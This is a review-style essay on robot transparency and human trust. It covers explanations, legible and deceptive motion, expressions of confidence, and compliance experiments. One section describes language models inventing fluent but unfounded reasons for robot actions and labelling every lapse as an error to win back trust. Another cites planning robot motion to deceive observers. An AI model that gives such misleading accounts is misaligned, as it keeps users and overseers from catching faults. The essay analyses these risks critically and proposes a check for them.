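Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, tested an explanation that people could not check. (This is Hong Wang, not the Wang who led the scout robot experiments.) They showed 176 people a video in which a home healthcare robot says it is 4 p.m. and time for the user's medication, but the user remembers the time as 5 p.m. When the user questions the robot, one version gives a detailed explanation and shows its records, while the other just states the time.

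113 people said they would take the medication at 4 p.m., 53 chose 5 p.m., and the rest gave other answers. The explanation had no significant effect on this choice or on trust, but it changed how people accounted for the conflict. With the explanation, 22% thought the user had made a mistake, compared with 50% without it, and 35% thought someone else had changed the robot's information, compared with 5% without it.

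The researchers regard the preference for the robot's time as a tendency to overtrust. But the video never shows which time is correct, and the viewers couldn't check it against their own memory. People forget medication times, so choosing the robot's time isn't obviously a mistake. The evidence of overtrust is stronger for the 16 people who blamed the robot for the conflict and still chose its time.

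The explanation may also have made people less likely to follow the robot, although the difference was not statistically significant. Of the people who thought the user was at fault, 87% followed the robot, compared with 34% of those who suspected that someone had changed its information. The explanation led fewer people to blame the user and more to suspect a change. Overall, 59% of people followed the robot that explained itself and 69% followed the one that didn't. With 88 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 24-point drop to a 4-point rise. Any drop would be a general shift towards caution, because people couldn't tell from the video whether caution was right.

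### Speech, text and images

Few of these experiments compare forms of explanation fairly, because the content usually changes along with the form. Edmonds's plan panel produced more trust than the text summary, but it was also more detailed and appeared while the robot was moving, whereas the text came afterwards. In the 2025 experiment, pictures, rules and ordinary language all raised trust, which suggests that timing and detail may matter more than the medium.

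A robot's face and voice can also affect how much people trust it, though a regretful expression doesn't show whether the robot has fixed a fault. In *Believing in BERT* (2016), a robot that had made an error apologised, looked regretful and tried to correct it. People trusted this robot more and felt less frustrated with it than with a less expressive one, which nobody chose as their favourite. The apology also told people that something had gone wrong, so its content may partly explain these results.

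An image can appear on the object the robot is about to use, so people don't have to match words to objects. In *An analysis of the role of different levels of exchange*, San Martin, Kildal and Lazkano (2025) had 24 people construct toy buildings with a robot arm while wearing a headset that added images to their view and played sounds. The headset also tracked their gaze, and if they looked at a block for 600 milliseconds, the system registered it as the one they wanted.

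The researchers tested three levels of information. People preferred the middle level, which showed them how the robot had interpreted their gaze and then let it fetch the block. The highest level also required them to confirm that they wanted the robot to move. The system could pick out the wrong block, since its object recognition scored 0.72 on a measure where 1 is perfect, but its signals let people notice when it did.

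This preference makes sense when a mistake means only that the robot brings the wrong toy block, because confirming every movement would take more time than it saved. If the robot were handling something dangerous, the extra step could be worth the annoyance. We can't tell from a study of preferences how much information people need to catch errors, because they may prefer whichever level takes the least effort.

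### Explanations written by language models

Edmonds's team wrote the text summary themselves, based on the robot's action plan, and noted that software could generate such text. A language model can now do this for almost any robot, but its explanation is only as informative as the material it works from. A model that receives the robot's plan, probabilities and sensor readings can put them into ordinary language, much as the scout robot filled in stock sentences from its own calculations, while one that receives only a list of the robot's actions has to guess the reasons.

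Suppose a robot opens 80 bottles out of 100 and fails with the other 20, mostly because its grip is too weak. An explanation based on its force readings mentions a weak grip in 15 of the failed attempts and 4 of the successful ones. If the explanation mentions a weak grip, the chance that the attempt failed is 15 in 19, or 79%. If it doesn't, the chance is 5 in 81, or 6%. A language model given only the action list writes "I pushed the cap down to release the lock, then twisted it" for all 100 attempts. Because this explanation is the same every time, the chance of failure is still 20% after people read it.

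Better writing can't fix an explanation that has no connection to what went wrong. It may do harm, because a fluent model can produce a plausible reason for almost any action. If a fault makes the robot turn left, the model explains why left was best, and it would have justified turning right if the fault had caused that instead. Unlike a placebic reason such as "because I am a robot", an invented reason sounds relevant. The same problem can arise when a language model controls the robot itself, because when someone asks why it acted, it writes a new answer that may not match what caused the action.

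An invented reason can sometimes help people catch an error if it makes a claim they can check. If a robot says it turned left to avoid a crowd, anyone who can see that the other corridor is empty can tell that the reason is false. A language model with its own view of the scene might also notice an obstacle the robot missed. Its warning would be useful as a second observation, even though it wouldn't explain the robot's choice.

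Recent evidence on fluent but wrong explanations comes mainly from advice on screens. GPT-4's fluent rationales misled people in the neuroradiology study cited by *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, but inaccurate explanations didn't raise trust in the 2019 classifier experiment. False announcements didn't reliably raise trust in Alhaji's robot either. Feedback may explain part of the difference, because Alhaji's participants saw within seconds whether the robot could loosen a screw, while a person reading a brain scan may wait much longer to learn whether the diagnosis was right.

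A language model could also choose whichever explanation best restores trust. Kox (2025) found that trust recovered more fully when a robot explained a lapse as an error than when it explained it as a choice. This difference can make sense if the explanation is true, because engineers may be able to fix an error, whereas a robot that made a deliberate choice will probably make it again in the same situation. But if a model calls every lapse an error because errors are easier to forgive, people will expect improvements that will not happen.

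Developers can check for this by changing the cause of an action and seeing whether the explanation changes too. For example, they could weaken the gripper of a bottle-opening robot without telling the language model. If the model still writes that the robot pressed firmly and released the lock, users can't rely on its explanations to detect a weak grip.

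## Movement that shows a robot's goal or its limits

People also draw conclusions from how a robot moves, whether or not its designers intended this. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) found that legible motion, which reveals the robot's goal early, can conflict with predictable motion, which is what people expect once they know the goal.

People expect a robot arm to move efficiently, so a direct reach is usually the most predictable. But when two cups stand close together, direct reaches for them start out much alike, so the arm has to swing wide to show early which one it is reaching for.

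### Scoring a path

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, turned this idea into a score that a robot can use to choose its path:

Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

P is the probability that an observer assigns to the true goal after watching the movement up to time t. The weight f(t) is larger at the start, when the goal is hardest to guess. The score is therefore a weighted average of P, with a maximum of 1.

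To estimate P, the robot assumes that observers expect it to waste little effort. For each possible goal G, it works out how much effort the path so far would have wasted if G were the goal:

waste = C + V(from here to G) − V(from the start to G)

C is the cost of the movement so far, and V is the lowest cost of any route between two points. The probability of G is proportional to e<sup>−waste</sup> times the probability the observer gave G beforehand.

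In an invented example, two cups stand 10 cm apart, and the robot's hand starts 40 cm in front of the midpoint between them. The observer initially considers both cups equally likely targets, and cost is distance in centimetres. If the hand is d centimetres closer to the right-hand cup than to the other, the odds in favour of the right-hand cup are e<sup>d</sup> to 1. After moving 10 cm forward on a direct path to the right-hand cup, the hand is only 0.41 cm closer to it, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. If the hand has moved the same 10 cm forward but swung 6 cm to the right, it is 1.94 cm closer, and the odds are about 7 to 1.

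| Distance moved forward | Weight | Chance of right-hand cup, direct path | Chance of right-hand cup, wide path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 3 | 60% | 87% |
| 20 cm | 2 | 77% | 98% |
| 30 cm | 1 | 96% | over 99% |
| Legibility score | | 0.72 | 0.93 |

The wide path is only 6% longer, but the observer can be almost sure of the goal by the halfway point.

This model sets no limit on how far the hand can swing to show its goal. Wasted effort counts equally against both cups, so an arm that lurched 30 cm to the right would seem almost certain to be heading for the right-hand one. A real observer might decide that the robot was reaching for something else or had broken down. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited how far the path could depart from the one people expect. In their tests with novice users, exaggeration made the goal clearer within that limit, but more exaggeration confused people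 and made them less confident that they knew the goal.

### Making tea with a robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup while the person collected ingredients from bins of the same colour, so a person who recognised the robot's goal early could start sooner.

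Each participant worked with three versions of the robot. One moved predictably and another legibly. The third used "functional" motion, which reaches the goal without hitting anything but may twist and turn on the way. The researchers generated several functional paths and used the least legible one, so this version was less legible than functional motion typically is.

The main test was an order with the cups close together. People identified the right cup a third faster with legible motion than with predictable motion, and they were slowest with functional motion. For an earlier order, with the cups further apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion because a direct reach already made it clear which cup the robot was reaching for.

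Legible motion did not significantly shorten the whole task compared with predictable motion. Some people recognised the cup early but looked back at the robot to check their guess. This took extra time and suggests that they did not accept a clear movement uncritically.

People rated the functional robot significantly lower than the other two on trust and on how fluently they worked with it. The legible robot's ratings were slightly but not significantly higher than the predictable one's, and 12 of the 18 people liked it best. All three versions fetched the cups they reached for, so success rates can't explain the difference in trust. However, one of the trust statements was "I trusted the robot to do the right thing at the right time". A robot that leaves its partner unsure of its goal is less useful, so lower trust in the functional version was reasonable.

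People also misremembered what they had expected. Those who found legible motion easy to work with tended to call it natural or even efficient, and some thought the direct reach had started towards the wrong cup. In a follow-up, Dragan and colleagues asked 16 other people only which movement matched their expectations, and these participants chose the predictable one about 70% of the time. Ratings of predictability may therefore partly measure how easy a robot was to work with.

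Several people saw a hidden purpose in the functional motion, though it had none. One said the robot had "tricked" them, and a couple rated this version the most intelligent of the three.

### Hesitation and speed

A robot can also express doubt through movement. *Expressing a robot's confidence with motion-based artificial subtle expressions* (2013) describes a robot that turns slowly and hesitantly towards a person before giving advice it has low confidence in. Terada, Yamada and colleagues (2013), in *Expressing Certainty of a Mobile Robot with Artificial Subtle Expressions*, tested the delay and the slowness of the turn separately and found that the delay contributed more.

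A pause can signal doubt without a screen, but it is less precise than a percentage and may have other causes. Suppose a robot pauses before 18 of its 20 doubtful recommendations and, because its software is slow, before 18 of its 80 confident ones. Half of its pauses then have nothing to do with doubt.

In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (2018, first presented in 2017), Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the timing of a robot arm that always carried a cup along the same path. Forty people rated four versions. A pause made the robot seem less confident and less competent. Higher speed made it seem more confident but hardly more competent. In a second experiment with 40 people, more changes of speed also lowered both ratings.

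Zhou's team explain this with a model in which people assume that a robot takes measurements as it moves, and that it measures better when it is slow or still. The robot balances the time it takes against the uncertainty that remains:

cost = k × duration + 1 / final precision

Precision is the inverse of variance, and k sets how much time matters. Suppose a confident robot starts with a precision of 1, an unsure one starts with 0.5, and a pause adds 0.5 to either. The pause cuts the confident robot's variance from 1 to 0.67 and the unsure robot's from 2 to 1. The unsure robot's reduction is three times as large, so an observer has reason to read a pause as doubt. Across eight timings, the model's predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's average ratings of confidence. When the team fitted the model to random data, the correlation averaged only 0.3.

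The drop in perceived competence could hurt calibration. A pause before a doubtful movement is useful if it leads people to watch that movement closely, but not if it makes them doubt everything the robot does. We can't tell from the ratings which would happen, because people judged separate versions of one movement and never had to decide whether to rely on the robot. Speed could have the opposite effect and make people trust the robot too much. An engineer who makes an arm faster to save time also makes it look more confident, even if it is no more likely to be right.

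Some movements raise trust without giving people any evidence about the robot's ability. In an experiment by Maehigashi and Yamada (2025, *Interaction Design for AI Interfaces and Robots Incorporating Motion*), 193 people and a small robot took turns solving arithmetic problems. The robot made no mistakes in the first of three rounds. In each of the other two, it got three of its five answers wrong and then apologised, either standing still or bowing its head.

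After the third round, people trusted the robot more if it had bowed at a constant speed or abruptly than if it had stood still. A bow copied from a human's movement made no significant difference. The effective bows did not help people predict which problems the robot would get wrong, so the extra trust was not calibration. The extra trust also may not have affected how much people relied on the robot. They could choose whether to answer further problems themselves or let the robot answer, but Maehigashi and Yamada report only the trust ratings.

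### Showing what a robot cannot do

If a robot stops when it detects that it can't finish a task, a person watching might not know what it was trying to do. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) designed movements that show both the goal and the obstacle. The robot's hand stays where it got stuck, while the rest of the arm moves as the hand would have moved. For example, if a cup is too heavy to lift, the hand keeps hold of it while the elbow rises.

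The robot's software searches for a smooth, collision-free movement in which the elbow, shoulder and base best imitate the missing movement of the hand. The robot makes the attempt three times, quickly, and returns more slowly each time. People in preliminary tests found this timing and repetition the clearest.

In the main experiment, 120 people watched a simulated robot fail at one of five tasks, such as lifting a heavy cup or pushing an immovable shelf. Half saw the new movements, while the others saw the robot repeatedly approach the object and back away. When people ranked four possible goals, 95% of those who saw the new movements put the right one first, compared with 60% of the others. The benefit was greatest for pushing, since a hand around a cup already suggests lifting.

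People also ranked five possible causes of the failure. The true cause had an average rank of 1.98 with the new movements and 3.02 without them. Even someone who understood the movement perfectly could have ranked the true cause second, because one of the alternatives was that the robot wasn't strong enough, which looks the same as the cup being too heavy.

Afterwards, people saw both versions and rated the one with the new movements as more trustworthy and a better teammate. Both versions had failed completely, so the ratings did not reflect success at the task. Higher trust could still be reasonable, as it was for the robot arm that truthfully announced "I cannot", because a partner who sees the elbow rise knows to empty the cup or lift it themselves.

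Kwon and colleagues hope that such movements will also help people judge what else a robot can do, but they did not test this. They could have asked, for example, whether the same arm could lift a half-full cup. The method works only when the robot detects the problem and its hand can't move any further, so it can't reveal a failure to grasp or see something, and it would not have exposed the scout robot's broken camera.

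### Clearer behaviour and higher trust

*Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of explanations and clear behaviour while developing a 26-statement questionnaire about how transparent a robot seems. The questionnaire gives separate scores for illegibility, explainability and predictability. In the first experiment, 322 people each saw one of eight illustrated scenarios about a robot on its way to a charging station. The scenarios covered every combination of high and low explainability, legibility and predictability.

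Explainability, legibility and predictability all increased people's trust in the robot's performance. Explainability and legibility also increased moral trust, which covers qualities such as honesty and goodwill, but predictability had no significant effect on it.

In the second experiment, 901 people who spoke English, German or Italian watched a video of the humanoid robot Pepper behaving either more or less transparently. Greater transparency raised trust in its performance by 0.73 standard deviations and moral trust by 0.38. The experiment changed the robot's explanations and behaviour together, so it can't show how much clear behaviour contributed.

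People did not distinguish these qualities as clearly as the researchers did. In the illustrated scenarios, improving the robot's explanations raised its predictability ratings more than making it more predictable did. Similarly, people in the tea experiment said they had expected whichever movement was easier to work with.

The higher trust scores don't show better calibration, because neither experiment varied how reliable the robot was. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that transparency can lead to overtrust. The rise in moral trust is particularly hard to justify as a judgement of character, because a robot that makes clear it is going to recharge has not shown that it is ethical. But part of the moral trust score measures candour, which the more informative robot did show.

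### A clear movement towards the wrong goal

Legible motion shows what a robot is about to do, but not whether it should. In the tea experiment, the robot's choice of cup determined the order, so it could not choose the wrong cup. Suppose instead that customers chose the cup's colour and the robot sometimes reached for the wrong cup. Legible motion would then lead a partner who hadn't seen the order to start collecting the wrong ingredients sooner.

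Legible motion gives a partner who has seen the order more time to stop a wrong reach. For example, if a reach takes six seconds and a direct movement reveals the goal after three, the partner has three seconds to intervene. If legible motion reveals the goal after two, the partner has four. Legible motion can help people catch mistakes, but only if they know the right goal some other way.

The observer also has to assume that the robot isn't moving to deceive. *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan's doctoral thesis (2015), extends the mathematics of legibility to deception. A robot could, for instance, choose the path that makes the wrong cup look like its most likely target.

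*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) separates three judgements about a moving robot. Participants watch ten short videos, predict what the robot will do next, and rate how confident they are in each prediction. They also rate how far they would trust the robot to move safely around people. The predictions and confidence ratings can show whether people are confident only when they are right. But someone can correctly predict that a robot will turn left without knowing whether the turn is safe.

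Testing whether legible motion improves calibration requires a robot that sometimes chooses the wrong goal. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used such a robot. (Shuangge Wang, who led this research, is not the Wang who led the scout robot experiments.) Sixty people supervised a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes in holes of matching colours. If they thought it was about to make a mistake, they could guide the arm by hand to the right hole.

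Each person supervised 64 placements. For half the people, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of placements without help, and for the rest, 25%. Its movements were predictable, legible or deliberately misleading, with ten people in each combination of ability and movement. People knew from the colours where each shape belonged, so a clear movement towards the wrong hole could reveal a mistake early. However, half of the robot's mistakes were misses close to the correct hole, which would have been harder to spot from the path.

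Contrary to their expectations, Wang and colleagues found that people more often withheld necessary corrections from the incompetent robot and gave unnecessary ones to the competent robot. But people had three times as many chances to miss a necessary correction with the incompetent robot, and three times as many chances to make an unnecessary one with the competent robot. The differences indicate worse judgement only if they hold as a share of those chances.

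With legible or predictable motion, people also reacted more readily to poor movements by the competent robot than by the incompetent one. A mistake may stand out more when a robot is usually right. Or people may have grown tired of pushing the incompetent robot's arm, which needed correcting in 48 of 64 placements. If so, they left wrong movements alone because they had given up on the robot, not because they trusted it.

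Wang's team had also predicted that legible motion would help people judge when either robot needed correcting, but the paper's abstract does not list this among the findings. The experiment is therefore not evidence that legible motion improves calibration, though its design is important because it tests legible motion with a mistaken robot.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) applies legible motion to a robot arm that a person helps to steer. The robot estimates which object the person wants and moves in a way that shows its estimate. The person always knows the right goal, so a clear movement could help them correct a wrong guess early. In a test with 15 people and two objects close together, the researchers measured steering effort and asked participants how intuitive the robot's behaviour was and how well they had worked with it. Less steering effort would be a good sign only if people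 still overruled wrong guesses, because it could also mean that they simply let the robot choose.

If a robot is unsure of its goal, exaggerating its movement toward its best guess could give people a false impression of certainty. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend that robots move more predictably as their uncertainty grows, and give way or ask for clarification when movement can't resolve it. In the shape-sorting task, for example, an arm could stop above the holes and ask which one to use. This would help when the robot detected its uncertainty, but people would still have to catch the mistakes it made with confidence.

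## Expertise, personal differences and stakes

Some people are better than others at catching a robot's confident mistakes. A ship's officer may notice that an autonomous vessel is turning the wrong way when a passenger watching the same screen doesn't. But a better display may still help both equally. Suppose officers reject 70% of wrong manoeuvres without a display and 80% with one, while passengers reject 30% without it and 40% with it. Expertise makes a large difference to reliance in this example, but it doesn't change the display's effect, because both groups gain ten percentage points.

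A difference in how much a display helps experts and novices is hard to detect. If it helps experts twice as much, an experiment with equal numbers of each needs nine times as many people to detect the difference as to detect the display's average benefit. A small experiment that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that experts and novices respond alike. The same problem arises when testing whether the benefit depends on people's attitudes to robots or on how serious a mistake would be.

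### Navigators and other professionals

Developers of autonomous ships expect people in control centres on shore to supervise the ships. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reports how 34 professional navigators read the displays of a system that steers a ship clear of collisions and shallow water. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations, half of them complex, with four levels of transparency.

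The same team's *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023) describes prototypes of the displays. The simplest showed the ship's planned track for the next 18 minutes and whether it meant to give way. A fuller one showed the vessel on a collision course in red and marked where the ship had room to manoeuvre. The fullest added the state of the system's sensors and every other vessel the system had identified. In the complex situations, obstacles blocked some of the ship's escape routes.

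With more information on the display, the navigators had better situation awareness and no higher workload, but they took longer to understand the system's plan when the display included the system's reasoning. Complex traffic generally made everything harder, however much the display showed, but transparency cancelled its effect on how well the navigators understood the system's reasoning. So a display's benefit can depend on how difficult the situation is.

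None of these outcomes shows whether a navigator would have stopped a bad manoeuvre. The navigators' awareness may also have been better partly because they could read the answers off the screen. The extra reading time matters little if the ship has 18 minutes, but van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution when decisions are urgent.

Other professionals have benefited from transparency too. Instructor pilots made good use of a graph showing an icing aid's confidence. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* covers three experiments with licensed crews in nuclear power plant simulators. In two of them, displays showed what individual controllers and protection systems were doing, which appears to have helped the crews. The third experiment, which used software that carried out whole procedures, qualified that finding.

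None of these experiments gave the same display to experts and novices. Comparing them with experiments on students would not isolate the effect of expertise, because the tasks and displays also differ. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that some researchers recruited non-experts even for military tasks.

A direct comparison would also need a display that novices can read. According to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the doctoral thesis that includes the ship experiment, the designers observed and interviewed 11 navigators, then developed the displays with five. The prototypes used abbreviations such as "GW" for give way. A novice who did badly with the prototypes might lack seamanship or just not know the abbreviations.

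### How expertise could help or hurt

An expert can compare the robot's opinion with an independent one of their own. In a hypothetical example, a robot chooses between two options and is right 80% of the time. It reports high confidence in three-quarters of its choices and is right about 90% of those. It reports low confidence in the rest and is right about half of them. A person whose errors are unrelated to the robot's forms their own opinion first, then follows either that opinion or the robot's, whichever is more likely to be right.

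| Person's own accuracy | Best result without the confidence display | Best result with it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 60% | 80% | 82.5% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 80% | 87.5% | 7.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |

A confidence display helps most when the person is about as accurate as the robot. Someone who is guessing has no better answer to use when the robot's confidence is low, and someone who is right 90% of the time gains nothing by deferring to it. Some training could therefore make the display more useful to a novice, but further training could make it useless.

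People also need expertise to check the reasons a system gives. Suppose the ship's system labels an approaching vessel "head-on" when it is crossing from one side. A navigator can see that the label is wrong and that a different rule of the road may apply, but a novice sees only more evidence that the system has analysed the traffic.

Experts can also overrate themselves. In the example above, someone who is right 70% of the time but believes they are right 95% of the time would overrule the robot even when its confidence is high, and would do worse than a novice who always follows the robot. Familiarity may lead experts to skim. An officer who has watched a thousand uneventful crossings might glance at the planned track and ignore the reasoning beside it.

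*Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* recommends simple explanations for everyday users and detailed ones for developers, partly to avoid overloading people. This is sensible if the simple version keeps any information that would reveal a mistake. Everyday users have less knowledge of their own to draw on, so a summary that omits the robot's uncertainty could harm them most.

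### Lay users who learned about a weakness

The skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues (2026) tested an on-screen AI rather than a robot, but it shows how lay people respond when they hear about a system's limitations. One group saw no example outputs beforehand. A second group saw examples in which the AI was confident, a third saw examples in which it was unsure, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's output.

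The warning did not make people more suspicious. Those who received it rated their trust in individual outputs at 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 67 in the group that saw no examples. Their ratings did not differ significantly from those of the three groups that saw examples without the warning, so the examples may explain as much of the increase as the warning does. The effect on calibration also came from comparing the warned group with the group that saw no examples, and it appeared with only three of the six benchmarks of the AI's performance.

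People's calibration did not measurably improve over the 15 cases, but they had little to learn from because the researchers did not reveal the true diagnoses. A dermatologist could have formed an opinion from each photograph, but most lay people could judge only how plausible the output looked.

Ventura's team measured what participants knew about AI and about the signs of skin cancer. Neither significantly predicted trust in individual outputs, though the AI quiz was too unreliable to support a firm conclusion. People who were familiar with similar AI systems trusted the outputs slightly less. These results concern only trust. The analysis adjusted for knowledge and familiarity but did not test whether either changed the warning's effect.

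### Attitudes and prior experience

Prior experience with robots raises the same difficulty. In the illustrated scenarios that Angelopoulos and colleagues used, it was significantly related to people's trust in and acceptance of the robot. But they included experience as a control, so the result doesn't show that experienced people responded differently to explanations. RoboLeader's second experiment comes closer to showing such a difference, since people with high and low complacency scores differed in how much wrong advice they rejected when they saw reasons, but not when they didn't.

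Lin, Panganiban and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in the Danger Zone*, examined whether attitudes to robots affect which explanations people trust. They had 118 psychology students travel a simulated city route ahead of a motorcade. At each of 24 stops, the students looked for signs of danger, such as broken windows, abandoned bags and angry people. A robot then reported that the place was safe or threatening and said why. For half the students, the robot based its verdicts on physical evidence, such as traces of chemicals or an X-ray image of a weapon. For the rest, it inferred people's emotions and intentions from signs such as their breathing or posture.

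The basis the robot gave for its verdict made no significant difference to trust overall. Students trusted the robot much more when its verdict matched what they could see (about 4 on a five-point scale) than when it didn't (about 2.5). When the robot reported a threat in a scene that looked safe, students trusted it slightly more if it cited physical evidence. But there was only one such scene, with seven people near a bus stop, so the difference may reflect the details of that scene.

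It can be rational to trust a robot less when its report contradicts the surroundings. Suppose 5% of calm streets and 60% of run-down ones contain a threat, and the robot detects 90% of threats but raises a false alarm in 10% of safe streets. Its alarm would be right 93% of the time in a run-down street but only 32% of the time in a calm one. But Lin and colleagues gave students no feedback on the robot's accuracy, so we can't tell whether the drop in trust was the right size.

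Students' attitudes did affect how they responded to the two kinds of explanation. Before the task, students rated their confidence in robots that judge people's emotions and intentions. These ratings correlated with trust at 0.42 when the robot gave psychological reasons, but at −0.10 when it gave physical ones. Confidence in robots that take physical readings also predicted trust only when the reasons were psychological, which the researchers had not expected. Perhaps prior opinions affect trust less when the reason given is an X-ray image of a weapon than when it is a claim to have detected aggression.

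The experiment provides some evidence that personal differences change how a message affects trust. But every student received some kind of explanation, so it can't show who would have been better off without one. The students also made no decisions that could turn out right or wrong.

Lin and colleagues suggest tailoring messages to people's attitudes, for instance by emphasising a robot's fallibility to those who see it as a human-like teammate. A correlation of 0.42 is too weak for such tailoring to work reliably. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, about 36% of people with above-average confidence in such robots would still trust this one less than average. Reminding them of its fallibility would wrongly lower their trust further.

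### Odd requests from a faulty robot

The students also rated how likely they were to act on the robot's recommendations. Averaged over the 24 scenes, these ratings correlated at 0.94 with their confidence in its assessments. The two ratings should often differ when lives are at stake, because a 32% chance of an attack is reason enough to stop a motorcade. The students may have given little thought to the consequences of an error, or they may have given similar answers because the questions were similar.

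*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) found a clear difference between trusting a robot and relying on it. Forty people came to a house, supposedly to have lunch with a friend, and found only the friend's robot. It worked properly for some of them, but for others it carried out the wrong commands and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. The robot then asked participants to throw away unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop and log in with a password it gave them.

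In *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues (2022) report that people rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy but were about as willing to do what it asked. Across both groups, 27 of the 40 participants poured the juice when the robot asked. With about 20 people per group, the true difference in compliance with that request could be almost 30 percentage points even if the groups' results were identical, so the robot's faults may have mattered more than the experiment could show.

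Compliance did depend on the kind of request, including whether people could undo its effects. This suggests that stakes influence reliance, but the requests also differed in other ways. For example, logging in to a friend's account invades the friend's privacy, while pouring juice on a plant may kill it. The experiment varied whether the robot was faulty, not how transparent it was, so it can't show whether an explanation would have made people more careful.

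In a companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), Salem's team analysed how participants explained their choices. Twenty-six said they followed instructions without question, six expressed regret, and eight mentioned being in an experiment. Nobody asked participants directly about this last point, so others may have had the same thought.

### Real doors

Washburn's team tested how students in a university library responded to a robot's increasingly serious requests. Students followed the robot and delivered the packages it carried, first to a public desk and then to a room that looked private. One route ended at an emergency exit with a sign warning of an alarm. Nobody opened the exit, even when the robot waited there for a minute or nudged the door.

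The team concludes that people did not overtrust the robot. But on that route the robot communicated only with simple sounds, and many students didn't know what it wanted. Their refusal may have come more from confusion than from caution about the alarm.

Information seemed to matter at the private room. Only 2 of 11 people who were alone went in to deliver an unlabelled package, compared with 5 of 7 whose package carried a destination. The label gave them a good reason to enter, so the extra compliance was probably justified. But the researchers used labels only on the private-room route, where nobody had to open an emergency exit. The experiment therefore varied both stakes and information but did not show whether a label would have persuaded anyone to set off an alarm.

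A robot asked Harvard students to let it into their residence, which was a real security risk as far as they knew. Robohub, a robotics news site, reports that people who were alone let it in 19% of the time, but 76% of the time when it claimed to be delivering cookies. The risk was the same throughout, so the experiment can't show whether the claim would have worked better or worse with less at stake. The claim may also have worked more because people found the cookies appealing than because it gave them information about the robot.

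### Simulated danger and small payments

Researchers can seldom expose participants to real danger. Salem's team point out that an ethics board would probably reject a truly risky experiment, and that telling people they were about to meet an unsafe robot could cause unacceptable stress. Even a convincing threat might not frighten participants who know that a university has approved the study. The volunteers in the staged fire alarm, for instance, did not find it very realistic.

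Simulated danger could distort results in either direction. Participants face little harm from accepting wrong advice, so they may check it less than they would in a real emergency, and the experiment would then exaggerate misuse. But they also read the robot's messages without fear, so the experiment may overestimate how well frightened people will use a display.

Small payments have a similar weakness. Ventura's participants received £7.20, and the 10% who best estimated the AI's accuracy earned another £1.50. Someone who raised their chance of the bonus from 10% to 20% by working harder would gain 15p on average. At the study's hourly rate, that pays for 45 seconds of extra effort, or three seconds per case. A person worried about a mole on their own skin would look longer. The bonus also rewarded estimates of the AI's accuracy, so nobody lost money by trusting a wrong result.

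### Crossing stakes with transparency

To find out whether stakes change a display's effect, an experimenter has to vary both the stakes and the display and test every combination. None of Salem's experiment, the library deliveries or the residence-hall test did this. Lin's experiment came closest, because it combined two kinds of explanation with three levels of visible danger. But the broken windows and angry crowds made a threat seem more likely without changing the consequences of a mistake.

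In theory, stakes should matter even to someone who uses a display perfectly. For example, the confidence labels that brought students no overall benefit in 2024 would have been more useful if wrong advice had had worse consequences. Experimenters could test this by making people wait after they accept wrong advice, which is a real but harmless penalty. Some people might wait ten seconds and others five minutes.

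Real people might also read more carefully when they lose five minutes for a mistake. If so, the display should raise their sensitivity (d′) more at high stakes than at low stakes. If they only became warier, they would reject more advice, both right and wrong, with or without the display. An experiment that tests high and low stakes, each with and without the display, could distinguish these responses.

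## What the reviews find and what else has been tried

Few experiments on robot transparency include enough people to detect a modest benefit, so researchers have combined their results. The first reviews had few experiments to combine. *Agent transparency* (Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft, 2020) covered five. A review by Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson the same year also covered five, including two that were in *Agent transparency*.

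van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, summarise both reviews. The first found some evidence that people use automation more accurately when it shows more, but extra information didn't consistently improve their performance. The second found the evidence inconclusive, partly because researchers had turned the same model of transparency into quite different displays.

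For their review, van de Merwe and colleagues screened 1,575 papers on safety-critical work and kept 17 studies, the oldest from 2014. The studies had between 10 and 176 participants, and 12 of them used students or other non-experts. Many reported too few statistics to calculate a pooled effect, so the reviewers compared the direction of the results. Workload rose in only two studies. Three studies found that people judged an aid's proposals more accurately when the aid was more transparent, and none found the opposite.

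The review leaves out trust and does not count how many of its 17 studies let the automation make mistakes. In six of them, people only watched, so they could not accept wrong advice or fail to take over. In the other 11, they judged proposals or supervised a system they could override.

A tally of favourable studies can hide harmful effects within them. One of the three favourable studies appears to be the 2021 experiment with the Recommender by Bhaskara and co-workers, in which fuller displays also made people less likely to reject wrong advice. Both findings could be true if one addition to the display helped people and another harmed them.

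*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) is a broader review. According to Rajabiyazdi (2023), who compared the reviews, it covered 81 studies and looked at performance, workload, trust and situation awareness, but made only partial statistical claims. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites all three reviews (2020, 2022 and 2023) as showing that transparency can make people's use of automation more accurate.

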